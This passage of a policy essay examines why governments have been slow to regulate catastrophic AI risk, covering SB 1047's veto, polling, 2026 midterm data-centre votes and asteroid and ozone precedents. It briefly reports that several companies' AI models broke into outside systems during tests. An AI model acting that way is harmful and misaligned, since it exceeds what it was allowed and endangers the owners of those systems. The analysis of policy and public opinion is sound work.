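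They also reject the expected-loss calculation. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes and no precise theory to estimate from, so published probabilities are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They warn that early rules can lock in the wrong categories. For instance, a law that labels all AI in insurance "high-risk" treats software that reads scanned forms the same as software that refuses claims.

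*AI as Normal Technology* still supports transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as "no regret" policies, which help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. It opposes attempts to limit who can have powerful AI, such as licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these limits to fail as training becomes cheaper, and to leave society dependent on a few models that share the same flaws.

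Narayanan and Kapoor have since made clear that slow adoption does little to protect against misuse. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted their view of the economy but not of safety, and argued that the most urgent disputes over AI policy are about whether AI is normal. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They agreed that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and that schools, hospitals and power grids were at real risk. They argued that the answer was to strengthen the defences of such targets and to screen orders for synthetic DNA, since downloadable models were only months behind the best closed ones. A day later, in their newsletter, they and three co-authors acknowledged "mounting evidence" that AI agents could work alone for very long periods on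 certain tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main thesis, but it is now chiefly an argument about jobs and growth, and their view of misuse depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers.

In the May essay, an intervention is "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic three weeks later arguably did all three. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that governments would end up taking such steps if they neglected ordinary precautions.

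### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of California's SB 1047 is the clearest example of an official rejecting a safety law and giving reasons. The bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to switch off models they controlled, and would have let the attorney general hold them liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

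Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, and Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill imposed strict standards on large models even when people used them for basic tasks, and that it was not based on an empirical study of where AI was heading. But he agreed with the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms the bill addressed.

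Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, received it in June 2025, and signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. This is roughly what the theory of waiting recommends, because SB 53's disclosure rules are easier to correct than liability and shutdown requirements. Still, the law selects developers by computing power and revenue, so it did little to meet his objection about small models. The veto also left California without the yearly outside audits that SB 1047 would have required from 2026, which it still lacks, and in November 2026 the state was proposing emergency shutdowns again. The industry had opposed SB 1047, so the veto may have been a concession to it as well as a considered judgement.

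### Hidden costs and political time

Rules can do harm beyond the money companies spend on compliance. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in 2022 that patenting of implants fell by 35 percent after product liability seemed likely to expand. *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that any reasonable rules would come with many costly ones, because governments have reason to protect small, organised groups at everyone else's expense.

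Delays for outside testing can also be expensive. Suppose a new model would add 0.1 percent to American output, or about 30 billion dollars a year. Holding it back for 90 days would cost about 7.4 billion dollars, hundreds of times the 20 million that paperwork might cost. A 14-day review would cost about 1.2 billion. The 90-day review would be expensive, but at the value US agencies place on preventing a death, it would still pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed every American by one in 460,000. This objection hardly applies to incident reports, whistleblower protection, published plans and DNA screening, because they do not delay a release.

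Legislators' time is also limited. An AI law that lowered every American's chance of death by one in a million would save 340 expected lives, and one that lowered it by one in 100,000 would save 3,400. A road safety law that was certain to save 1,000 lives would do more good than the first and less than the second. Since nobody has measured how much AI laws reduce the risk, a legislator could choose the road safety law in good faith. This is a better reason to postpone a long fight over licensing than to neglect DNA screening, which could probably pass without much debate.

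### Whose catastrophe?

In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2024) raise a different objection, based on values. The founders of existential risk studies defined existential risk by the loss of humanity's future potential, which Nick Bostrom linked to reaching the highest feasible level of technology. Under his definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress would count as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree.

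They trace the definition of "existential risk" to three beliefs: that humans should develop into something better, that the best world is the one with the greatest total well-being, and that the far future matters most. They argue that each is a minority view and that few people hold all three. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes the second belief. People who ignore warnings about existential risk may therefore understand them but not share the values behind them.

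This is a strong objection to arguments that depend on trillions of future lives, but it does little to explain slow action on AI. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would want to avoid extinction, and surveys by Schubert and colleagues and by Coleman and colleagues support this. Cremer and Kemp also don't defend waiting. They criticise the philosopher Toby Ord for recommending research on safe advanced AI when he could have recommended delaying advanced AI, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. If the public shared their view, it might want stricter rules than Congress has considered.

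### How far the replies succeed

Advocates of early action reply that a legislator does not need to know which experts are right. Suppose the legislator gives 1 percent weight to experts who see a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that would kill every American, and 99 percent to experts who see no chance. The combined probability is 0.1 percent, and a measure that removed a hundredth of that risk would be worth 34 billion dollars. This argument works well for measures that are unlikely to make anything worse, but not for licensing, because if concentrating AI in a few companies had even a small chance of causing a catastrophe, the same calculation would count against licensing.

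The more successful reply is that someone has to gather the information. In the example of the two standards, the legislature learns the answer after two years whatever it does. If it would still not know by then, acting now would be worth 40 million dollars and waiting only 20 million. Sam Altman has said, in an interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues, that the only way to deal with AI's risks is "to ship product and learn". But the public learns from a release only if the developer reports what went wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the danger from misaligned AI to an asteroid that had about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth until astronomers settled the matter by continuing to observe it.

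Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock base a policy on this point in LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026). They propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but require reporting and transparency, protect whistleblowers and hire experts, so that they can regulate competently later. Libertarians may fear that a government with such powers will find reasons to use them, and Bullock (2026) admits he cannot promise that it won't. This worry is fair for a new regulator, but much less so for a rule that protects employees who report a danger.

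Events in 2026 have also weakened the claim that evidence is missing. Anthropic restricted a model because of its hacking ability, and several companies' models broke into outside systems during tests. A legislator can no longer reasonably call AI-assisted hacking speculative. These events provide much less evidence about the probability of extinction, so Hinton and LeCun could both keep their views on it.

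Waiting was therefore defensible for licensing and limits on development, at least while the evidence was thin. The same reasoning is a poor defence of the delay in reporting and testing, because a government waiting for better information would be collecting it. In October 2026 the US government had no settled channel for incident reports and kept its testing framework secret. In their May essay, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that Washington had taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing, which both camps support. They attributed this to a system with too many points at which somebody can block a decision, rather than to prudence.

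## Is the public unconcerned, or is AI a low priority? Polls and elections

Each explanation for slow action on AI implies something about public opinion. If people do not feel a rare threat, or think it is far off, they may express concern when a pollster mentions it but will seldom bring it up themselves. If they do not believe the warnings, few will express concern even when asked. Olson's argument about organised interests implies that a large majority wants safety rules and does not get them. The signalling view predicts that politicians will neglect AI safety most when voters of both parties agree about it, because supporting it then does not set any politician apart. Polls cannot refute the view that waiting is reasonable, since that is a claim about good policy, but they can show whether voters are also willing to wait.

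### What people say when asked about AI

Americans are uneasy about AI. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026 (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, and only 8 percent thought it was too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said "too fast". About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

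Whether concern is growing is less clear than how widespread it is. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39 percent of Americans think AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier but close to the 40 percent recorded in 2023. Among people aged 18 to 29, however, the share rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026. Much of the worry is about work, and 79 percent of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years.

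Most people also want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, and 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Such answers are easy to give, so polls are more informative when they make people choose between two things they might want. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll from December 2025 that did this. Eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

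The alternatives a pollster offers strongly affect how much support a policy appears to have. For its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), the AI Policy Institute gave 1,007 likely voters three pairs of options for governing the most advanced AI systems, on 10 and 11 June 2026. Mandatory standards beat no regulation by 78 percent to 8, and a ban on more powerful AI beat no regulation by 63 percent to 17. But when voters chose between a ban and mandatory standards, only 21 percent chose the ban and 66 percent chose standards. A campaigner could still report the 63 percent as majority support for a ban. The institute campaigns for AI safety and wrote the options, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution, but the preference for mandatory standards over both alternatives is clear enough.

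These results count against the simplest version of the idea that the public does not believe the warnings. People seem to distrust those in charge more than those who warn. Gallup found that 27 percent trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, and in the AP-NORC poll 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. Many may also expect not to get what they want whoever wins, and so have little reason to vote on the issue. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), another campaign group, found that nearly three-quarters of Americans supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, while half expected companies to use minimal safeguards in building AI as capable as a human expert.

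### What people name without a prompt

Gallup regularly asks Americans an open question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" When Gallup (2026) asked it between 1 and 19 July, less than half a percent named the advancement of computers or technology. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* puts the share at 1 percent in both August and September. In September, 30 percent named the government or poor leadership, 13 percent the cost of living and 10 percent immigration. People may give more than one answer, and the September answers add up to 133 percent, so few people named technology even as an additional answer.

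The 1 percent is a rough count of people worried about AI. In a sample of 1,000 it would be about ten people, some of whom may have had social media or phones in mind. Someone who fears losing a job to AI might instead have said "unemployment", which also got 1 percent. Even if everyone who gave either answer was thinking of AI, the total would be about 2 percent, compared with the 64 percent who say AI is moving too fast.

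The pattern probably extends beyond the United States. Between March and October 2025, Gallup polled about 1,000 people aged 15 and over in each of 107 countries about their country's biggest problem, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) lists the economy, work, governance and safety as the leading concerns worldwide. People abroad still express plenty of unease when asked directly about AI, though often less than Americans do. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI ranged from 50 percent in the United States and Italy to 16 percent in South Korea.

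The political scientist Christopher Wlezien warned in 2005 that researchers read too much into Gallup's question, because the answers reflect both how important people think a subject is and how badly they think things are going. In February 2009, during the financial crisis, 86 percent of Americans named an economic problem, but in January 2020 only 10 percent did. The economy was doing better by then, but its importance to Americans had hardly fallen that much. Similarly, a person who thinks AI will matter more than anything else this century, but has not yet seen it do much harm, may well answer "inflation". Replacing "problem" with "issue" in the question does not seem to help much, since Will Jennings and Wlezien later found that Britons gave similar answers to both versions.

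Gallup's 1 percent figure therefore shows that few people regard AI as a severe present problem, which is not quite the same as low salience. How people vote is better evidence of salience.

### The midterms of November 2026

Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked voters after the election what had driven their vote. Its head, Brent Buchanan, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent", in a discussion reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). But when Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, the same voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

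CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which more than half of voters called data centres a major factor in their vote. These results differ from Cygnal's largely because the pollsters asked people to do different things.

| What people had to do | Pollster and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the pace of AI | AP-NORC, September | 64% said too fast |
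| Name a problem without a list | Gallup, September | 1% named technology |
| Give the country's most important issue | NBC News, October | 3% said AI data centres |
| Say whether data centres were a factor in their vote | CBS News, November | More than half said a major one |
| Say what drove their vote | Cygnal, November | 1% said AI |

Voters can call prices, democracy, health care and data centres all major factors, but they can name only one as the most important issue. About four in ten voters named the economy and about three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026). That left about 30 percent for all other issues combined.

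Neither kind of question shows how many people would have voted differently if data centres had not been an issue. In the exit polls, though, most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, and most of them still voted for Republican candidates, which suggests that this concern did not outweigh party for them.

The evidence from campaigns is mixed. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. But Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) concedes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so the subject no longer set anyone apart. Campaigns in difficult races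 may also have been more willing to try a new theme, in which case the advertisements did not cause the worse results.

Voters showed their opposition to data centres much more clearly when they could decide the matter directly. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*, reports that voters passed 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped data centres. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement for certain developments. Four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*.

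Public opinion on data centers had moved quickly. In September 2025 a national poll by Heatmap, a climate and energy news outlet, found the public evenly split, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Thirteen months later, 71 percent of Ohioans in a Bowling Green State University poll wanted a temporary ban on new data centers. The two polls covered different populations, so the size of the change is uncertain.

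Salience hardly matters in a ballot measure, because voters do not have to weigh data centres against inflation or abortion. People who rank an issue twentieth can still vote on it directly, whereas when electing a senator they also weigh party loyalty and the issues they care about more. This is probably the main reason the same electorate could rank AI last and still defeat data centres almost everywhere.

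### What the data-centre votes say about fear of catastrophe

People gave practical reasons for opposing data centres. Trapnell lists water, electricity, land, noise and the strain on local power grids, and Reason considers electricity prices the main worry. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that worry about AI's effect on the environment had also grown over the year. Buchanan heard people in focus groups call data centres "soulless" places where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether the buildings would be used for surveillance.

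The practical complaints are all about harms that people can see, that fall on their own town, and that have already begun or soon will. Suppose a data centre raises the electricity bills of 5,000 households by 200 dollars a year each. The total of 1 million dollars a year is tiny beside the expected loss from a catastrophe, but every household gets a bill, knows whom to blame and can vote on the building. A small rise in the chance of extinction has no such visible effect on them. This contrast fits the psychological view, because neighbours can picture a data centre, and the discounting view, because they pay for it now. It also fits Olson's view, because a town is a much smaller group than a nation, so it does little to show which of the three is right.

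Opposition to local data centres is weak evidence that voters fear catastrophe. A town that bans data centres usually sends them to another town, where the same companies can train the same models. The ban therefore helps residents worried about their power bills but does almost nothing for those worried about extinction. CBS News asked voters about a data centre in their own community. A pollster could separate the two motives by also asking about one in a distant state. Voters who oppose data centres because of where AI is heading should object to both, so if most opposition disappeared with distance, local costs would explain it.

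Broader anxiety may have played some part. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who took part in the discussion with Buchanan, thought that worries about AI affected how people saw the buildings, and noted that Democratic and Republican areas voted much alike. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters were angry because they felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". That complaint about AI is closer to fear of losing a job or a familiar way of life than to fear of an engineered plague. Mamo also warned against treating the votes as a national mandate.

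Some safety advocates nevertheless see the anger as an opportunity, because the public already distrusts the industry and a capable politician could direct that distrust towards safety rules. But it could just as easily lead only to action on power bills. A governor who makes data centres pay for their own electricity would satisfy many of these voters without making AI models safer.

### Does a low priority keep popular rules from passing?

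Low salience matters partly because governments don't always do what most people want. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips examined 39 policies in the American states, on subjects from abortion to education, in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012). State policy agreed with the majority's view only about half the time. Opinion still clearly mattered, since states where a policy was more popular were much more likely to have it. Both can be true if a bare majority is seldom enough. For example, if states adopted a policy only once 70 percent of residents supported it, a state with 75 percent support would have the policy, but one with 60 percent would not, despite its majority. Salience was one of the strongest influences on whether policy matched opinion, alongside how professional the legislature was and whether its members faced term limits.

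A majority that hardly cares can also lose to a minority that cares a lot. Hill (2022), in *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action*, shows how this happens even when candidates want only votes and money plays no part. In Hill's model, two voters prefer one policy and a third prefers the opposite. Getting the preferred policy is worth 1 to a voter who cares little and more than 2 to one who cares intensely, and the more it is worth, the more it raises the chance of winning that person's vote. A candidate who knew how much everyone cared would side with the minority when:

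number in minority × their intensity > number in majority × their intensity

One voter who cares intensely about an issue outweighs two indifferent opponents, but not if either opponent also cares intensely. Candidates cannot observe how strongly voters care, and voters have reason to exaggerate, so those who care most signal it credibly by giving money or time, for example by donating, volunteering or attending meetings.

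Some evidence from the Senate supports the idea. Laurent Bouton, Paola Conconi and colleagues found in 2021 that, as re-election approached, Democratic senators voted more in favour of gun rights and Republican senators more in favour of the environment. Retiring senators did not change in this way. The shifts make sense if small groups of voters who care about one subject punish senators for recent votes on it, while most of the electorate does not notice.

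The model explains data centres better than it explains the lack of federal safety rules. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 78 percent preferred mandatory standards and 8 percent preferred no regulation. A vote-seeking candidate would side with the 8 percent only if they cared more than 9.75 times as much as the majority (78 / 8). Nothing suggests that many ordinary voters care that much about keeping AI unregulated. The intense opponents of AI rules are mostly companies and investors, who influence politicians more through money and lobbying than through their own votes. Because most of the public already agrees with safety campaigners, they could succeed with a modest number of people who would visibly change their vote over AI, without making it everyone's top issue.

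Other observers think attention does more harm than good. In a 2021 essay on "Secret Congress", the journalist Matthew Yglesias and the analyst Simon Bazelon argued that Congress passes a good deal of useful bipartisan legislation as long as few people are watching. Once a bill becomes famous, they argued, each party asks who will get the credit, and cooperation breaks down. The political scientist Frances Lee had already found that when a president takes up an issue, Senate votes divide more along party lines, even on subjects with little ideological content, such as space exploration.

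On the Secret Congress view, a campaign that made AI safety famous could ruin its chances in Congress. The Senate talks of September 2026 fit this view because they stalled when attention to AI was high, though they faced other obstacles too. DNA screening is harder to explain, because it has stalled despite drawing little attention and having support from both parties. The examples used to support the view are also quiet bills that passed. Members introduce more than 10,000 bills in a typical two-year Congress and pass a few hundred. Most of the rest fail with little public attention, and they would have to be counted too to show that quiet helps.

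Public attention probably helps a measure that politicians are neglecting or an industry is blocking, but quiet is probably better when the parties would otherwise fight over it. Voters had not yet divided sharply over AI in the autumn of 2026. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on the subject and 21 percent the Republicans, and similar shares of each party's supporters wanted AI kept under human control. A campaign for attention is less risky while that lasts, but voters could quickly divide if a president mocked the danger or the opposition adopted it as a cause.

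### Do warnings of extinction distract people from present harms?

Reading about AI as a catastrophic threat can make people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about harms AI is already doing, such as bias and disinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report this finding in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, different groups read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms or its benefits. Whatever they had read, participants worried more about the present harms than about catastrophe. These results are evidence against a long-standing complaint by critics of the safety movement that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

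The finding agrees with research on COVID-19 and climate change, in which a new worry did not displace an old one. But the pandemic did displace attention to the climate, so the finding does not settle whether discussing extinction draws attention away from bias. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern shortly after people had read a few headlines, and reading one headline in an experiment does not stop anyone from reading another. Newspapers and legislatures have limited time, and discussing extinction may well leave them less of it for bias.

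Experiments of this kind also leave open whether concern leads to action. A 2026 trial by Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest and public opinion, addressed this more directly. It tested how messages about eleven different AI harms affected about 3,500 people's willingness to act, as well as their concern. A professional policy advocate, who described the trial in a discussion with the AI safety campaigner Charbel, thought the results complicated the advice to bundle every harm into one campaign. The advocate added that some messages and messengers do more harm than good with some audiences. Coleman and colleagues' lesson on multiplying probability by harm, which most people learned without changing their priorities, also suggests that a better-informed public won't necessarily be more active.

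### What legislators know and believe

Politicians respond to what they think voters want, which may differ from what voters want. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior congressional staff in April 2026 on which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Inflation was chosen by 93 percent of the staff, and AI or data centres by only 6 percent, behind energy and crime. Democratic and Republican staff hardly differed. Cygnal's 1 percent suggests that the staff were right about AI itself. They seem to have been less accurate about data centres, which more than half of voters later called a major factor, although opinion was still changing in April. A 2019 study by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes also found that senior congressional staff were often badly wrong about what their own constituents wanted.

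Punchbowl News asked staff about voters' priorities, not about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Much of the evidence on how politicians see that risk comes from campaigners. In 2025 ControlAI, a group that wants strict limits on superintelligence, published an account of its briefings with more than 70 members of the British Parliament and the devolved legislatures. It estimated that 80 to 85 percent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots. About one in three later supported its campaign. Legislators who accept such a meeting are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, so the rest may know less about it and be less likely to support the campaign. Signing a statement also commits most politicians to little, so it is weak evidence of concern.

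Charbel credits one ControlAI employee with getting Canadian members of parliament from several parties to speak publicly, which led to hearings on superintelligence. He also reports that 39 of the 535 members of the US Congress (about 7 percent), 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by the middle of 2026, up from a handful in early 2023. Charbel says the number doubles roughly every five and a half months, but if the handful was five, it doubled about every 14 months on average over the whole period.

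People may also be more concerned about AI than they say in public. Charbel describes about ten civil-society organisations that privately took existential risk seriously but signed a joint document that named no risks. He also found that only about 9 of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI, or 0.6 percent, discussed the danger in truly existential terms. Another participant in the discussion used an AI model to search for any concern about loss of control or something similar, and found 108, or 7 percent. The counts differ mostly because the second included submissions that mentioned losing control of AI without saying what might happen next.

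Legislators may be just as cautious. The 496 members of Congress who had said nothing about loss of control may have been unaware of the risk, unconvinced by it, or waiting for colleagues to speak first. A briefing might help those who were unaware, but it would do little for those who already believed the warnings and feared looking foolish. A confidential survey could distinguish these groups if it covered members' own beliefs as well as what they thought their voters cared about.

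## Have governments acted before a disaster? Asteroids and the ozone layer

Governments sometimes deal with rare threats even when voters don't prioritise them, so AI's low place among voters' priorities may not prevent action. The United States pays astronomers to search for dangerous asteroids, although no asteroid has destroyed a city in recorded history. It also banned most spray cans that could damage the ozone layer, seven years before scientists reported a hole in it.

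The explanations for slow action on AI make different predictions about asteroids and the ozone layer. If Wiener is right that people neglect what they have never experienced, governments should do little until a vivid event helps people picture the danger. If discounting is the main problem, they should neglect asteroids most, because a large one may not arrive for thousands of years. If politicians act mainly to signal, they should announce a popular goal and then lose interest in funding it. If the obstacle is distrust of the people giving warnings, governments should act once outsiders can check the evidence. If organised interests are the obstacle, governments should find it easier to act on asteroids, since no industry loses from a telescope search, than on ozone, where a few chemical companies would lose sales. And if governments are waiting sensibly, they should fund cheap research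 first, and expensive protection only if the research finds a danger.

### From jokes to a search programme

For much of the twentieth century, few politicians took asteroid impacts seriously, and the scientists who did complained of a "giggle factor". That began to change in 1980, when the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two colleagues argued that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. They had found that clay from the time of the extinction contained unusually large amounts of iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. About a decade later, scientists identified a buried crater of the right age, roughly 180 kilometres wide, at Chicxulub in Mexico.

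Congress mostly responded to events in the sky, according to *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew by More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2023). In March 1989 an asteroid now called Asclepius passed the Earth at less than twice the Moon's distance, and astronomers noticed it only afterwards. Congress ordered a study the following year. In July 1994 the fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark marks, some as large as the Earth, that amateurs could see through small telescopes. That year a House committee asked NASA to catalogue within ten years every asteroid and comet over 1 kilometre wide that crosses the Earth's orbit (NASA OIG, *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards*, 2014). NASA opened an office for the work in 1998 and promised Congress it would find 90 percent of these objects within a decade. It reached that share in about 2011.

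In 2004 astronomers discovered Apophis, an asteroid about 340 metres wide, and for a few days gave it nearly a 3 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2029. They later ruled out that impact. In 2005 Congress set NASA the harder goal of finding, by 2020, 90 percent of all objects at least 140 metres wide, which is large enough to devastate a region.

None of these events hurt anybody. They made the danger easier to picture, as the psychological view predicts, but people did not have to live through a disaster first.

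The search for the largest objects was also an excellent bargain. Asteroids over 1 kilometre wide strike the Earth roughly once in 500,000 years. Suppose such an impact would kill a quarter of all Americans, or 85 million people. The expected loss is then:

85,000,000 / 500,000 = 170 American lives a year

170 × 10 million dollars = 1.7 billion dollars a year

In the 2000s NASA was spending about 4 million dollars a year on the search for asteroids. Once astronomers have found nearly all the large ones and none is on course to hit the Earth, most of the expected loss for the coming century disappears, even though a search can't stop an asteroid. If one had been on course, governments would probably have had decades to deflect it.

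### A popular goal without a budget

Congress did not say how NASA should pay for the 2005 goal, as Dreier's 2019 article on the same budget points out, and NASA missed the deadline badly. By April 2025 it had found about 45 percent of the objects, up from 24 percent in September 2014, according to its inspector general in NASA OIG's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). At that pace, NASA would reach the goal in about 2048:

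(45 − 24) / 10.6 years ≈ 2 percentage points a year

(90 − 45) / 2 ≈ 23 years

The inspector general mostly blames how NASA chooses its work. The agency's science divisions exist to make discoveries, and many scientists saw a search for hazards as a public service that should not take money from research. The search had to compete with projects such as the Mars rovers. In 2023 planetary defence (NASA's term for protection against asteroids) got 135.5 million dollars, 8 percent of the money for the four offices in its division. The search had one full-time manager in 2014, and in May 2025 the whole planetary defence office still had only one full-time civil servant. Another NASA office drafted a critical assessment in 2023 but never released it because the office expected senior officials to object.

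Americans supported monitoring asteroids, so the public was not the obstacle. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey cited by NASA OIG, six in ten Americans said it should be a top priority for NASA. Only 12 percent said the same of sending astronauts to the Moon, on which NASA spends billions of dollars a year. But Pew asked people to judge a list of NASA's tasks, so the answers measure concern rather than salience, and hardly anyone votes for a senator based on the candidate's views on asteroids.

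This fits the signalling view fairly well. A member of Congress could take credit for setting the goal in 2005 and would have gained little by funding it in 2006. But competition inside NASA would have produced much the same result even if no politician had cared about appearances.

Annual spending on planetary defence did eventually rise, from 3.3 million to 137.8 million dollars in 15 years by Dreier's calculation, although the case for it had hardly changed. Dreier's slides for The Planetary Society, *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years*, summarise the pattern as "External events drive policy" and "Internal events drive funding". In 2010, for example, President Obama chose an asteroid as a destination for astronauts, which made finding asteroids useful to NASA's most prestigious programme. The search budget rose from about 4 million dollars in 2009 to 40 million in 2014,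 and the search kept this funding even though the astronauts never went.

A neglected precaution can therefore get funding by serving a goal officials already have. Testing of AI models may have gained official support this way, since the White House's review of new models grew out of concern about hacking.

### A late telescope and a false alarm

NASA's main hope of meeting the 2005 goal is NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will detect dark asteroids by their heat and see some that approach from the direction of the Sun. The project needed 174.2 million dollars in 2023 but received 90 million. NASA OIG found that funding shortages helped raise its estimated cost from 1 billion to 1.6 billion dollars and delayed the launch from 2026 to as late as June 2028. NASA's *NEO Surveyor* gives September 2027 as the earliest launch date, and in October NASA (2026) announced that the sunshade, the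 spacecraft's largest component, was ready. The telescope should complete the search after 10 to 12 years of operation, between 2037 and 2040.

The sums are small for a government. According to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2025), a US spending bill for 2026 included $341 million for planetary defence, $300 million of it for the telescope. The total is about one dollar per American.

NASA has also tested a way to deflect an asteroid. In September 2022 it crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres wide, and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. ESA's NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026) reports that a European spacecraft, Hera, was photographing the pair by the end of October 2026. Jones's *China announces plan to build early-warning system for dangerous asteroids* (2026) reports that China's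 planned system would include spacecraft to watch for asteroids coming from the direction of the Sun. Rivalry between countries does no harm in this case, because one country's telescope does not make another country less safe.

The warning system had its most public test in early 2025, after astronomers found an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. In January the estimated chance of impact passed 1 percent, the level at which NASA's rules require it to notify the rest of the government. The estimate peaked at about 3 percent in February and fell to almost zero later that month.

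Such a rise and fall is normal. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross somewhere along a line 1.3 million kilometres long, and that the Earth, which is 13,000 kilometres wide, is on that line. The chance of a collision is 1 percent. If better measurements shorten the line to 430,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3 percent. Once the line no longer includes the Earth, the chance falls to zero.

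Officials had set the level for an asteroid warning in advance, and anybody with a good enough telescope could check the orbit of 2024 YR4, so officials did not have to decide whom to believe about it. Further testing may settle whether an AI model can help with a cyberattack, but no similar measurement will show within weeks that AI cannot cause a catastrophe.

### Spray cans before the ozone hole

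Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The danger was still a hypothesis, but its likely effect on people was clear. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) cites a 1971 scientific estimate that a 1 percent loss of ozone would cause 7,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year. An executive of DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told a Senate panel that the hypothesis was "purely speculative".

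American consumers acted before their government did, and cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1977 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate anything it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and endanger health, so the agency did not have to wait for proof. A year later the EPA banned CFCs from all but essential sprays. Sunstein says the public responded because skin cancer is easy to picture and giving up spray cans is little hardship.

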